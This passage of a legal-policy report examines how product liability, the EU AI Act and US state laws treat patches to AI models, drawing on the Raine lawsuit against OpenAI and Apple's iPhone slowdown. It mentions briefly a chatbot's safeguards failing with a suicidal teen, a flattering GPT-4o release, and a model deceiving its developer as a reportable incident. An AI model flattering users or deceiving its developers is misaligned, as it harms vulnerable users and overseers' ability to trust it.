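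The Raines' best example of a safer design may be a feature that OpenAI already used for another purpose. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that OpenAI automatically ended conversations over copyright but not over suicide. A jury would only have to imagine OpenAI connecting these two existing systems. OpenAI could reply that ending every flagged conversation would also cut off novelists, worried friends and people who might be helped by talking.

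The parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, after the suit, are more awkward for the family. The Raines allege that a reasonable company would have had parental controls and age checks from the start, but they also call the new controls "cosmetic" and say that a reporter got around them in minutes. Both claims can be true if better controls were possible, but a plaintiff who argues that a patch is worthless can't easily argue that it would have prevented the injury.

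In February 2026 OpenAI announced further work, including tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes these safeguards first, then introduces the lawsuits with the word "Separately".

### Public fixes as proof of knowledge

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most". The post listed safeguards the company hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In their amended complaint, the Raines call this an admission.

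The post is good evidence that the safeguards had a weakness, which OpenAI wrote that it had learned of "over time". It doesn't show that OpenAI knew before April 2025, which matters most for a claim that the company should have warned Adam's parents. The Raines argue that OpenAI either found the problem in testing or learned of it in the following months. They also undercut the post elsewhere by calling OpenAI's account of long conversations a "distraction" from its decision to drop the refusal rule.

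Test results published with a new model can also reveal weaknesses in an old one. The Raines point out that GPT-4o had a perfect score on one category of self-harm tests that used single questions. When OpenAI tested it on longer conversations for the GPT-5 system card, the score fell to 73.5%. OpenAI published that figure four months after Adam died, so it too doesn't establish when the company knew about the weakness.

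OpenAI can fairly complain that plaintiffs are punishing it for being open. The state attorneys general likewise cite OpenAI's own account of an incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But a company that says nothing faces other risks, as Apple found.

### Apple's slower iPhones

As a phone's battery ages, it may fail to supply enough power when the processor is busiest, causing the phone to shut off. In January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, an update that prevented some of these shutdowns by limiting the processor's peak speed on iPhones with worn batteries. The original release notes mentioned only bug fixes and security. In February Apple announced that the update had cut unexpected shutdowns on the iPhone 6s by more than 80%, but did not mention that it had made some phones slower.

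In December 2017, an owner wrote online that an iPhone had sped up after a battery replacement, and the maker of a popular speed test then published results showing groups of older iPhones running at reduced speeds. Apple confirmed within days that it was slowing the phones. It apologised, denied that it would ever "intentionally shorten the life of any Apple product", and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. In 2018 it let owners check their battery's condition and switch the slowdown off.

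Owners sued under consumer protection law, arguing that Apple had hidden the update's drawbacks. They also claimed trespass and computer intrusion, because Apple's software had impaired their phones. Apple replied that the owners had installed the update voluntarily. In October 2018 Judge Edward Davila dismissed parts of the complaint but let the trespass and intrusion claims continue.

Apple agreed in 2020 to pay US owners between $310 million and $500 million. The same year it agreed to pay $113 million to more than 30 states, whose attorneys general alleged that it had concealed the battery problem and profited when people bought new phones. It also had to give customers truthful information about battery health and performance. Apple did not admit wrongdoing or concede a defect in either settlement. Tesla settled with owners for $1.5 million in 2021 over its battery update, which NHTSA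 declined to investigate.

After the scandal, Apple kept limiting peak speed on phones with worn batteries, but it told owners and gave them a choice. This is the strongest evidence that Apple's silence did more damage than the fix itself. The batteries still mattered, because without them Apple would have had nothing to hide. The settlement shows only that Apple preferred paying to going to trial.

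The deception claims would transfer easily to a hosted chatbot, but the intrusion claims would not, because the provider changes its own servers and not the user's property. Apple announced the benefit of its update and left out the drawback, and an AI company does the same if it advertises faster answers without mentioning that the model now reasons less. An accidental change, such as OpenAI's cut to ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, would be much harder to present as concealment than Apple's deliberate design, at least until the company discovered the accident.

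### Failing to recall

A company that knows about a fault and leaves it in place may face a different claim, that it should have recalled the product. Companies usually respond that the common law, which judges make through their rulings, imposes no duty to recall. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement supports this defence, except that a seller can be liable for carelessly carrying out a recall that the government ordered or that the seller chose to start.

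Two main reasons support the rule. Tracing and repairing goods that people have already bought is expensive, and regulators are better than juries at judging when the expense is worthwhile. Makers would also have a reason not to improve their products if every safety improvement created a duty to recall older ones. The Supreme Court of Michigan refused to recognise the duty in 1995, in a case about an industrial metal press, because it thought the proper question was whether the machine was defective when it left the manufacturer.

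California, where many chatbot suits have been filed, is less protective of manufacturers. In 1994 one of its appeals courts held that failing to run an adequate campaign to retrofit a crane could be negligent in itself. Under the state's standard jury instructions, jurors now decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or retrofitted the product.

The reasons for the rule are much weaker for a hosted model. The provider keeps control of the model and can change every user's version at once, without tracing owners. The Raines allege that GPT-4o was defective when it "left Defendants' exclusive control". That phrase is standard in product cases but fits badly here, because OpenAI could alter the model until the last conversation. A plaintiff may not need a recall claim, because the provider supplies the service again each time someone uses it.

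Courts can also order a provider to act while a case continues. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account locked until a hearing in May, after his former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to patch its models, and OpenAI could comply without a recall campaign.

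The defence still partly holds. Finding a fix can take months even if installing it takes minutes, and a stricter filter blocks harmless requests, so a provider shouldn't be liable merely because it could have changed something. The defence is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers can publish a better version but can't replace the copies on other people's computers, so they are in much the same position as the maker of the metal press.

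The exception for voluntary recalls could also affect AI companies. If courts treated a patch as a recall, a company that began fixing a dangerous behaviour would have to do so with reasonable care. Adding an untested line to a prompt might then create liability that doing nothing would not, at least outside California.

### The dosing example in these lawsuits

In the main dosing example, the family would want to know what raised the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000. If an update did, they could plead that update as the defect and the launch version as the safer design. They would also want to know when the provider measured the higher rate. If it did so before their child's injury, they could argue that it knew and acted too slowly, and in California they could frame this as a failure to retrofit. A state attorney general could sue over the published rate even if no child was hurt, since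 parents were relying on a figure that was no longer true.

A plaintiff would have fewer arguments in Variant B. No earlier version was better, so the filter would be the only alternative design. The published rate was also accurate throughout, and parents could look it up, even though the release note mentions only "improvements" and not the unsafe doses that prompted them. Apple's notes similarly mentioned fewer shutdowns but not slower phones.

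## What AI and product liability statutes require when a model is changed

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI rely mostly on rules that courts developed for physical goods. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have since written rules for AI and software. In the EU, the AI Act regulates some AI systems before and after release, and the revised Product Liability Directive sets out when an injured person can claim compensation. The state laws deal mainly with the largest developers and the worst disasters.

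### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Others, such as many medical devices, are products or safety components of products that an outside body must approve under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

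A patch can put that assessment out of date. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The European Commission's *Article 43* then requires a new assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* words the test more broadly, covering any change that "may affect" compliance.

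A substantial modification means only that the assessment no longer describes the system, not that the old version was defective. CERRE points out that the definition doesn't distinguish improvements from changes for the worse. A provider that adds video analysis to a hiring tool probably needs a new assessment even if the old tool worked perfectly. A provider that repairs a badly faulty system may not need one if the repair restores the system to the state it originally assessed. The EU's general guide to product rules supports this reading, because it treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

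CERRE suggests that changes to filters, safety thresholds and system prompts could count, as well as retraining. But many ordinary changes are hard to classify. For example, a company might retrain a hiring tool on the last year of applications and find that its accuracy has shifted slightly between demographic groups, or the tool's maker might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, was still preparing guidelines on which changes count.

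Companies also often try a new version on some of their users first. The Act exempts testing before release but not testing "in real-world conditions", and CERRE thinks it is unclear which category these trials fall into.

Planned changes don't count as substantial modifications. The Act makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider described the changes in the first assessment, much as a device maker does in an FDA change control plan. CERRE notes that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment leaves fewer changes to reassess later.

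Even a planned change can cause harm elsewhere. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one company's system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's system uses the score to set how easily its alarms go off afterwards. The first company retrains its system as planned and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, so it may miss patients who are getting worse, even though neither company has made a substantial modification.

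The test barely applies to general-purpose chatbots, because they have no original assessment for a high-risk purpose to compare a patch with. A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on these duties, even though another company can change the underlying model.

### Correcting a system and reporting harm

Article 20 of the Act comes much closer to treating a patch as an admission. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its high-risk system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform distributors and deployers, the organisations that use the system. A provider that does so is in effect telling its customers that the system broke the law. As in US vehicle law, the duty can begin before the company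 has reached a conclusion.

If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider has to investigate the causes and tell regulators what was wrong and how it fixed the problem. The provider has to tell deployers, such as a clinic, about the correction, but it doesn't have to notify the public. The Act doesn't count people who use a system privately, such as a parent at home, as deployers.

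According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a system as malfunctioning if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. This test resembles the FDA's test for a recall, but under Article 73 the provider has to report the shortfall only if it contributed to serious harm.

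Article 73 also restricts patching. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft counts software updates and configuration changes to the components involved as alterations. A provider that added a filter the day after an injury without informing the authorities could therefore break the law. The rule shouldn't delay a fix much, because the provider doesn't need to wait for permission. A company that hosts its own model can also keep a copy of the old version for that analysis.

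The European Union gives providers a way to fix a system without conceding a breach. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets a company under investigation by the AI Office offer commitments. The Office can make them binding and close the case. It must publish its decision but need not find that the company broke the Act. Tesla similarly agreed to recalls while disputing NHTSA's analysis.

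### When the AI Act's rules start

Most of these duties have not started. The July amendments, published nine days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply, postponed those rules, including Article 20, to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 73 kept its start date of 2 August 2026. But the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see whom Article 73 binds before December 2027.

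High-risk systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt unless their designs change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives a company with an older system a reason not to redesign it. Rebuilding the system to remove a fault would subject it to every requirement, whereas patching over the fault with a filter would probably keep it exempt.

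One patching rule also covers ordinary AI products. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A general image generator falls under the ban if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that people observe or report, so a provider that ignores a reported gap risks having an illegal product. Because the law expects providers to close newly discovered gaps, a patch alone doesn't show that the system was unlawful before.

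### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, sets out the details. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code gives providers 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health and 10 days to report a death. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response, which would include any patch. A later report adds a root cause analysis and any connected pattern of near misses.

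The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

The Code also covers changes that have caused no harm. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and they must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer could do so. If a company deliberately makes such a change, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model.

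The Code requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A patch like the one that relaxed Fable 5's biology classifier could therefore require an updated report, but one that makes a chatbot curt or careless with medical arithmetic almost certainly would not.

### Software under the Product Liability Directive

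The EU has corrected the cutoff for the revised Product Liability Directive from 9 to 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The Directive treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, so European courts applying it won't have to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service. That question remains open in the California cases. The Directive also covers psychological harm, one of the reasons given on the legal blog Inside Privacy for expecting more claims.

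The new Directive replaces a 1985 directive that let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new Directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within the manufacturer's control. A hosted model stays under its provider's control, so the provider is responsible both for a patch that makes the model dangerous and for a safety patch that it failed to make.

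Claimants will also find it easier to learn why a company patched a model. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, which may require compiling records for the purpose. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries don't protect communications with in-house lawyers. An email asking one whether to call a patch an "improvement" might therefore reach the claimant.

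A court must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Once Article 20 of the AI Act applies, a provider's notice to its customers could greatly help a claimant rely on the second presumption. If the provider concedes in the notice that a system missed the Act's accuracy requirement, and the inaccuracy hurt someone, the claimant may need little other proof of a defect. The provider could still try to rebut the presumption.

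### Whether a better version proves a defect

Under the Directive, a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product" is already available or comes later. The Directive expressly counts updates and upgrades as better products. The 1985 directive had a shorter version of this rule.

The word "sole" limits the protection. A claimant can't win by pointing to a patch alone, but can present it alongside test results, complaints or internal emails. The US rule on later repairs can keep a patch out of evidence, whereas the Directive only limits what a court may conclude from it.

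Another provision favours claimants by requiring a court to consider any recall or other safety intervention by the manufacturer or a regulator when deciding whether a product is defective. The Directive's preamble adds that such a step does not by itself create a presumption of defect. A safety patch could fit either provision. It would not by itself prove a defect if the court saw it as a better product, but the court would have to weigh it as one factor if it saw it as a safety intervention.

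The Directive gives no test for telling an upgrade from a fix for a defect. A company would have an incentive to write "upgrade" in its release notes, so its reasons for making the patch seem a better guide than the label. Disclosure should help to reveal those reasons.

A quick fix may also weaken one of the manufacturer's defences. In most member states, a manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to discover the defect. A provider that used ordinary tests to find a fault a month after release would struggle to argue this. Finnish law excludes the defence.

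### How many countries are ready

All 27 member states have to pass national laws implementing the Directive by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

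If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on a directive against a private company, so a family in Spain may be left with the old rules for a while. National laws may also differ. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and Finland and Sweden have proposed looser wording for that condition. This could matter a great deal for AI models, because their makers can't fully explain the models' answers.

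The Directive also excludes chatbots that were on the market before the cutoff. Providers will keep patching those models, and it is unclear how extensive a patch must be to turn an old model into a new product.

### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models.

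California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. New York allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*).

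A quiet behavioural fix would almost never meet these definitions. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o, xAI's removal of Grok's bad instructions and Anthropic's repairs to Claude Code would all have gone unreported.

According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits may make the law reach further, because an auditor can compare what a company published with what it did and might notice a change that nobody had to report.

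Larger changes do require disclosure. In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so each company publicly sets its own threshold. In New York, a system card can serve as the transparency report, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company can patch a model many times without changing its framework.

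### When a patch makes a published framework misleading

California bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An update can make a framework untrue. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a classifier screens every biology question, and a later update quietly exempts some customers. The company could argue that the promise was true when published, but that argument would fail if it repeated the promise after the update, for example in its next system card.

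This rule is useful only for safeguards against catastrophe. An update that made the model worse at calculating children's doses would not make the framework any less accurate.

A patch can also expose differences between a company's public and confidential accounts. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, give the example of a crash in October 2023, when a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a full account. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court compared the two accounts and let key claims proceed. An AI company would risk the same comparison if it called a patch an "improvement" in public but described it to New York as the response to a critical safety incident.

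The court also found Cruise's claim that its cars were "fully driverless" too loose to support a lawsuit, but "Level 4" autonomy is a defined industry category, so investors could test that claim. Pao and colleagues therefore recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements. This is sensible advice for companies, but it encourages release notes that reveal little. A plaintiff can test almost nothing in "improvements to health answers", but could show that a company missed a stated rate of "1 unsafe dose in 1,000".

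### Patches that fall between the laws

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a gap that remains even for high-risk systems. Retraining, recalibration and interface changes often stay within the original assessment, so the provider doesn't have to repeat it, but they can still change how far people should rely on the system. A doctor may have learned over months which of its warnings to doubt, and an update can suddenly make that experience misleading. The paper doesn't call for companies to announce every change, since that would overload users with unimportant notices.

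The gap is much wider for ordinary chatbots, which have no original assessment. Apart from the ban on intimate images, these laws create duties when someone suffers serious harm, a model changes substantially, or a company's documents about catastrophic risk go out of date, and most patches involve none of these.

| Law | Main dosing example | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, assistant built on one of the most capable general-purpose models | Report to the AI Office within 15 days if the child's harm was serious | No report |
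| AI Act, assistant sold as a high-risk medical device, from August 2028 | Correct the fault and inform deployers | Possibly a new assessment, if the filter was unplanned |
| Product Liability Directive, assistant released after 8 December 2026 | The rise to 6 in 1,000 is strong evidence, and the filter may support it | The filter alone proves no defect |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No incident report | No incident report |

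In the medical device row, the provider in variant B could face more paperwork for its filter than the provider in the main example. The main patch restores the accuracy that the provider originally assessed. The variant B patch raises accuracy above that level and may also block some safe answers, so a regulator could decide that the original assessment no longer applies. Regulators would probably treat such a modest improvement as maintenance, but until the Commission publishes its guidelines, a cautious provider might delay the filter to check whether they would.

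For an ordinary chatbot, reporting depends on how badly the child was hurt. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems counts a hospital stay as serious harm, and by the same standard the injury would be reportable if the child was admitted. If the child was only sick for an afternoon, the provider would probably not have to report it under any of these laws, even though its assistant had become six times as likely to recommend an unsafe dose.

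## What a duty to disclose model changes could contain

To close this gap for ordinary chatbots, lawmakers would have to decide which changes a company must disclose, whom it must tell, what it must say, and whether an injured person can use the disclosure against it.

### Which changes should count

Abraham and Bucknall object to phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification" because lawmakers rarely tie them to measurable behaviour. The European Commission does have a numerical threshold for modified general-purpose models, but it is based on computing power and mostly concerns further training, so it misses changes to prompts and filters. The two researchers propose three triggers instead:

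| Trigger | What counts | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the system refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than a set distance while the model's name stays the same | Update the model's documentation |
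| Component | Any change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizers or computing power per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the hardest to evade because the provider doesn't decide whether a change matters. In both versions of the dosing example, the provider would have to log the new prompt line and the filter. But no one could tell from an entry reading "output filter added" whether the filter repaired a fault.

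The drift trigger depends on which prompts the tests contain. Suppose a set of 10,000 prompts includes 20 about children's medicine, and a patch changes the answers to all 20 but no others. Only 0.2% of the answers have changed, so a threshold of 1% would miss the patch. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones to make it harder for companies to tune their models to the test. They accept that this would not eliminate the problem.

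The capability trigger could discourage safety patches. A filter that blocks unsafe doses changes what the assistant refuses, so it might require a full evaluation. If the evaluation had to come first, parents would keep getting unsafe answers until it was finished. A sensible law would let the company ship the fix immediately and evaluate it afterwards.

### Changes that affect how people rely on a system

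Ferrario and Hatherley would require disclosure when an update could upset users' justified reliance on a system, even if the system still meets every legal requirement. They imagine a hospital tool that reads brain scans and recommends whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or keep monitoring. After eight months, new scanner firmware changes the images slightly, so the maker retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations flip more often in borderline cases.

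A model change can mislead doctors who are used to the old version. Hatherley cites research in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with an AI system until they relearned its behaviour. A better model can therefore make decisions worse for a while, which is a reason to disclose updates even when they don't fix a defect.

Ferrario and Hatherley turn this into a rule. The maker keeps a list of measurements, $m$, covering qualities such as accuracy and robustness. At each update it compares the current list with the list from launch, and it discloses the update if the distance between them, $\Delta$, exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

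$$\Delta\big(m(t_0),\, m(t_i)\big) > \varepsilon$$

Here $t_0$ is the launch date and $t_i$ is the date of the update. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the measurements. A larger change, such as accuracy falling below 0.9 in the paper's illustration, would require a stronger response, for example restoring the old version.

Comparing each update with the launch version catches small changes that add up. If the disclosure threshold is 3.5 and five updates each move the measurements by 1 in the same direction, no update differs enough from the previous one to require disclosure, but the fourth and fifth differ enough from the launch version.

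In the dosing example, the rule could require a maker to disclose an enhancement but not a repair. Suppose the maker measures unsafe doses per 1,000 conversations, with a disclosure threshold of 0.4. If the rate rose from 1 to 6 without an update, perhaps because parents began asking about a different medicine, the maker would have no update to disclose. The patch then returns the rate to 1, so the distance from launch is zero and the maker doesn't have to disclose the patch either. In variant B, the rate falls from 1 to 0.5, a distance of 0.5, so the maker has to disclose the change. Lawmakers could fix this by also requiring a comparison with the system just before the patch, which would give a distance of 5 in the main example.

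### "Material model change" in government

US government agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that when an agency updates a system that helps decide, say, disability claims, it can in effect change the rule it applies without the public process that a rule change requires. Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, would require notice of a "material model change" and gives four factors for identifying one:

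- whether the update changes outcomes, such as the share of claims approved
- whether it changes which evidence drives the decisions
- whether it affects some groups differently from others
- whether it replaces the system's basic architecture rather than retraining it

For larger changes, the agency would have to give notice, explain the expected effects and update its file on the system. It would only have to log smaller changes, because requiring the full process for every adjustment would keep the technology from changing.

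The factor about evidence goes further than the other proposals. If a system starts to rely on medical records instead of work history, it may approve the same share of claims, but applicants still need to know which documents to send. Caputo suggests detecting such shifts by comparing the model's internal activity on the same cases before and after retraining. This is a research method rather than a routine test, and an agency that buys its model from a vendor may not have the access needed to use it.

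All three proposals measure a change against the system's earlier behaviour rather than the maker's promises. This removes much of the advantage that the FDA's test gives to makers who promise little. But a company that never tests its system has nothing to compare, so the law would also have to require certain tests.

### Whom to tell

Companies change their systems so often that notifying everyone of every change would be useless. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks AI for a combined 4.1 years and found nine suspected changes, about two per endpoint each year. That count omits changes their method can't detect, such as most filters. Another host, Nebius, told them that it makes changes regularly.

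Ferrario and Hatherley therefore give different people different amounts of detail. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short banner in the tool that reads "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". Hospital managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full record. The hospital would also acknowledge the notice. Suppose that, four days after the update, a junior doctor wrongly keeps an elderly patient under observation. Without the acknowledgement, the maker can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can show that the doctor knew the tool had changed.

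Developers who build products on a model have different needs, because a format change that a reader would barely notice can break their software. Chishti and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped some structured answers in extra data that their prompts had not asked for. They also cite an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They propose that developers set their own pass marks, such as 100% correct formatting, and adopt an update only if it meets them. This works only if the provider gives advance notice and keeps the old snapshot available. Most updates can wait while developers test them, but an urgent safety fix can't.

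The provider of a hosted chatbot can also target its notices much better than a carmaker. If it stores conversations, it could message only the parents who asked about children's doses while the rate was high. It would have to search medical conversations, which some users would dislike, and it would miss people who used the assistant without an account or through another company's app. Even so, a message to a few thousand affected parents is much more likely to be read than a changelog entry.

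### What to say

Ferrario and Hatherley list four things a notice may need to cover: changes in measured performance, changes in behaviour, changes in where the system is safe to use, and the reason for the update in plain language. The most useful facts for deciding whether a patch repaired a fault are the rates before and after it, and the dates.

A provider worried about trade secrets can announce that it added a filter for children's doses without publishing the filter. When a dispute depends on technical details, Caputo proposes that courts let the other side's experts see them under a protective order, which restricts further disclosure. Caputo adds that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights. That is a reasonable condition for a government contract, but a company selling a general chatbot hasn't agreed to it.

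If the patch blocked a jailbreak, a detailed notice could help attackers. The company could publish only the dates and success rates and give the technique to a regulator.

The duty would still rely on companies to report accurate numbers. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing, which would let outsiders check those numbers. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, work for non-commercial purposes and notify the provider. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist the triggers, which would raise costs, expose companies to audits and limit how freely they can update their models. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have similar rules, but acknowledge that the risks of AI are not identical.

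### Whether the notice can be used against the company

Lawmakers could treat disclosure as an admission. US vehicle law comes close, since a recall letter must state that the company has decided there is a defect. This gives injured people strong evidence, but it punishes companies for being candid. In the 1990s the brewer Coors received a large fine after reporting air pollution that Colorado's regulators might never have detected. Businesses then pressed for legal protection.

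A second design bars people from using the disclosure to prove fault. By 2000, 21 US states had partly done this by creating an "audit privilege" for information that companies uncover when checking their own compliance with environmental law, according to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000). Some states added immunity from penalties. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* reports environmental groups' objection that many of these protections let polluters escape the consequences of their actions. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also opposed the state laws, partly because they kept information from the public.

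Under its own 1995 policy, the EPA reduces penalties only for a firm that finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it voluntarily and promptly deals with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar protection for AI companies, with exceptions for serious cases and bad faith. Caputo would similarly have courts presume that the technical side of a government agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had properly audited its AI system. A challenger could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit missed.

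*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a proposal for India, words this idea more loosely. It suggests liability protection for "good-faith reporting", which is a weaker condition than prompt reporting because a company can honestly report a fault a year late.

### How a company would weigh disclosure

A company that cares only about money will disclose a fault if disclosure costs less than the chance of being found out multiplied by the cost of being found out:

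$$D < p \times S$$

Suppose disclosing a model change counts as admitting a defect and costs the company $4 million in compensation and lost business. If the company says nothing and outsiders find out, it pays $10 million, because juries and regulators punish concealment. If the chance of discovery is 15%, silence costs $1.5 million on average, so the company stays silent. It would disclose only if the chance were above 40%.

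The company can also wait. Suppose that half the time it gets some warning before the story breaks, such as a call from a reporter, and can still disclose first. Late disclosure costs $4 million if the notice counts as an admission. If the law never allows the notice as evidence of fault, assume disclosure costs $1 million, early or late. If the law protects only prompt notices, early disclosure costs $1 million and late disclosure costs $4 million.

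| Design | Cost of disclosing now | Average cost of waiting, 15% chance of exposure | Average cost of waiting, 45% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice counts as an admission | $4 million | $1.05 million | $3.15 million |
| Notice never usable to prove fault | $1 million | $0.83 million | $2.48 million |
| Protection only for prompt notice | $1 million | $1.05 million | $3.15 million |

The $0.83 million is 15% of the average of $1 million and $10 million. At a 15% chance of exposure, the company discloses immediately only if the law limits protection to prompt notices. Unconditional protection gives it little reason to disclose early, because it can always claim the protection at the last minute. The two protective designs differ only slightly in these figures, and different assumptions could erase the difference, but a deadline would still have an advantage.

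Better detection can lead companies to disclose sooner. The chance of exposure depends on whether outsiders notice a change and can connect it to a fault. If they notice 30% of changes and make the connection half the time, the chance is 15%. If cheap monitoring lets them notice 90%, the chance rises to 45%. A company would then disclose immediately under either protective design, but would still wait if its notice counted as an admission. Lawmakers who insisted on treating notices as admissions could instead raise the penalty for silence, but at a 15% chance of exposure, the cost of being found out would have to rise from $10 million to about $49 million.

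Monitoring is less useful in the main dosing example, because the cheapest tests would miss a filter that blocks only unsafe doses. A compulsory component log would help more, since it would show outsiders where to look. Giving regulators the power to demand the provider's test results would help even more.

The calculation assumes the company knows about the fault and has patched it. If the law punished only silent patches, a company might leave a fault unfixed or avoid testing for it. The duty to disclose should therefore start when the company discovers the fault, as carmakers' duty does, and a company should not escape it by failing to run ordinary tests.

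### Does legal protection work?

The clearest evidence comes from aviation. Between 1968 and 1971, the US Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines immunity from punishment for near misses that they reported. It received an average of 1,620 reports a year, according to the economists McKenzie and Shughart in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*. After the immunity expired in 1972, the number fell to 231. An 86% drop is hard to explain by safer flying, though officials acknowledged that press attention also affected these figures.

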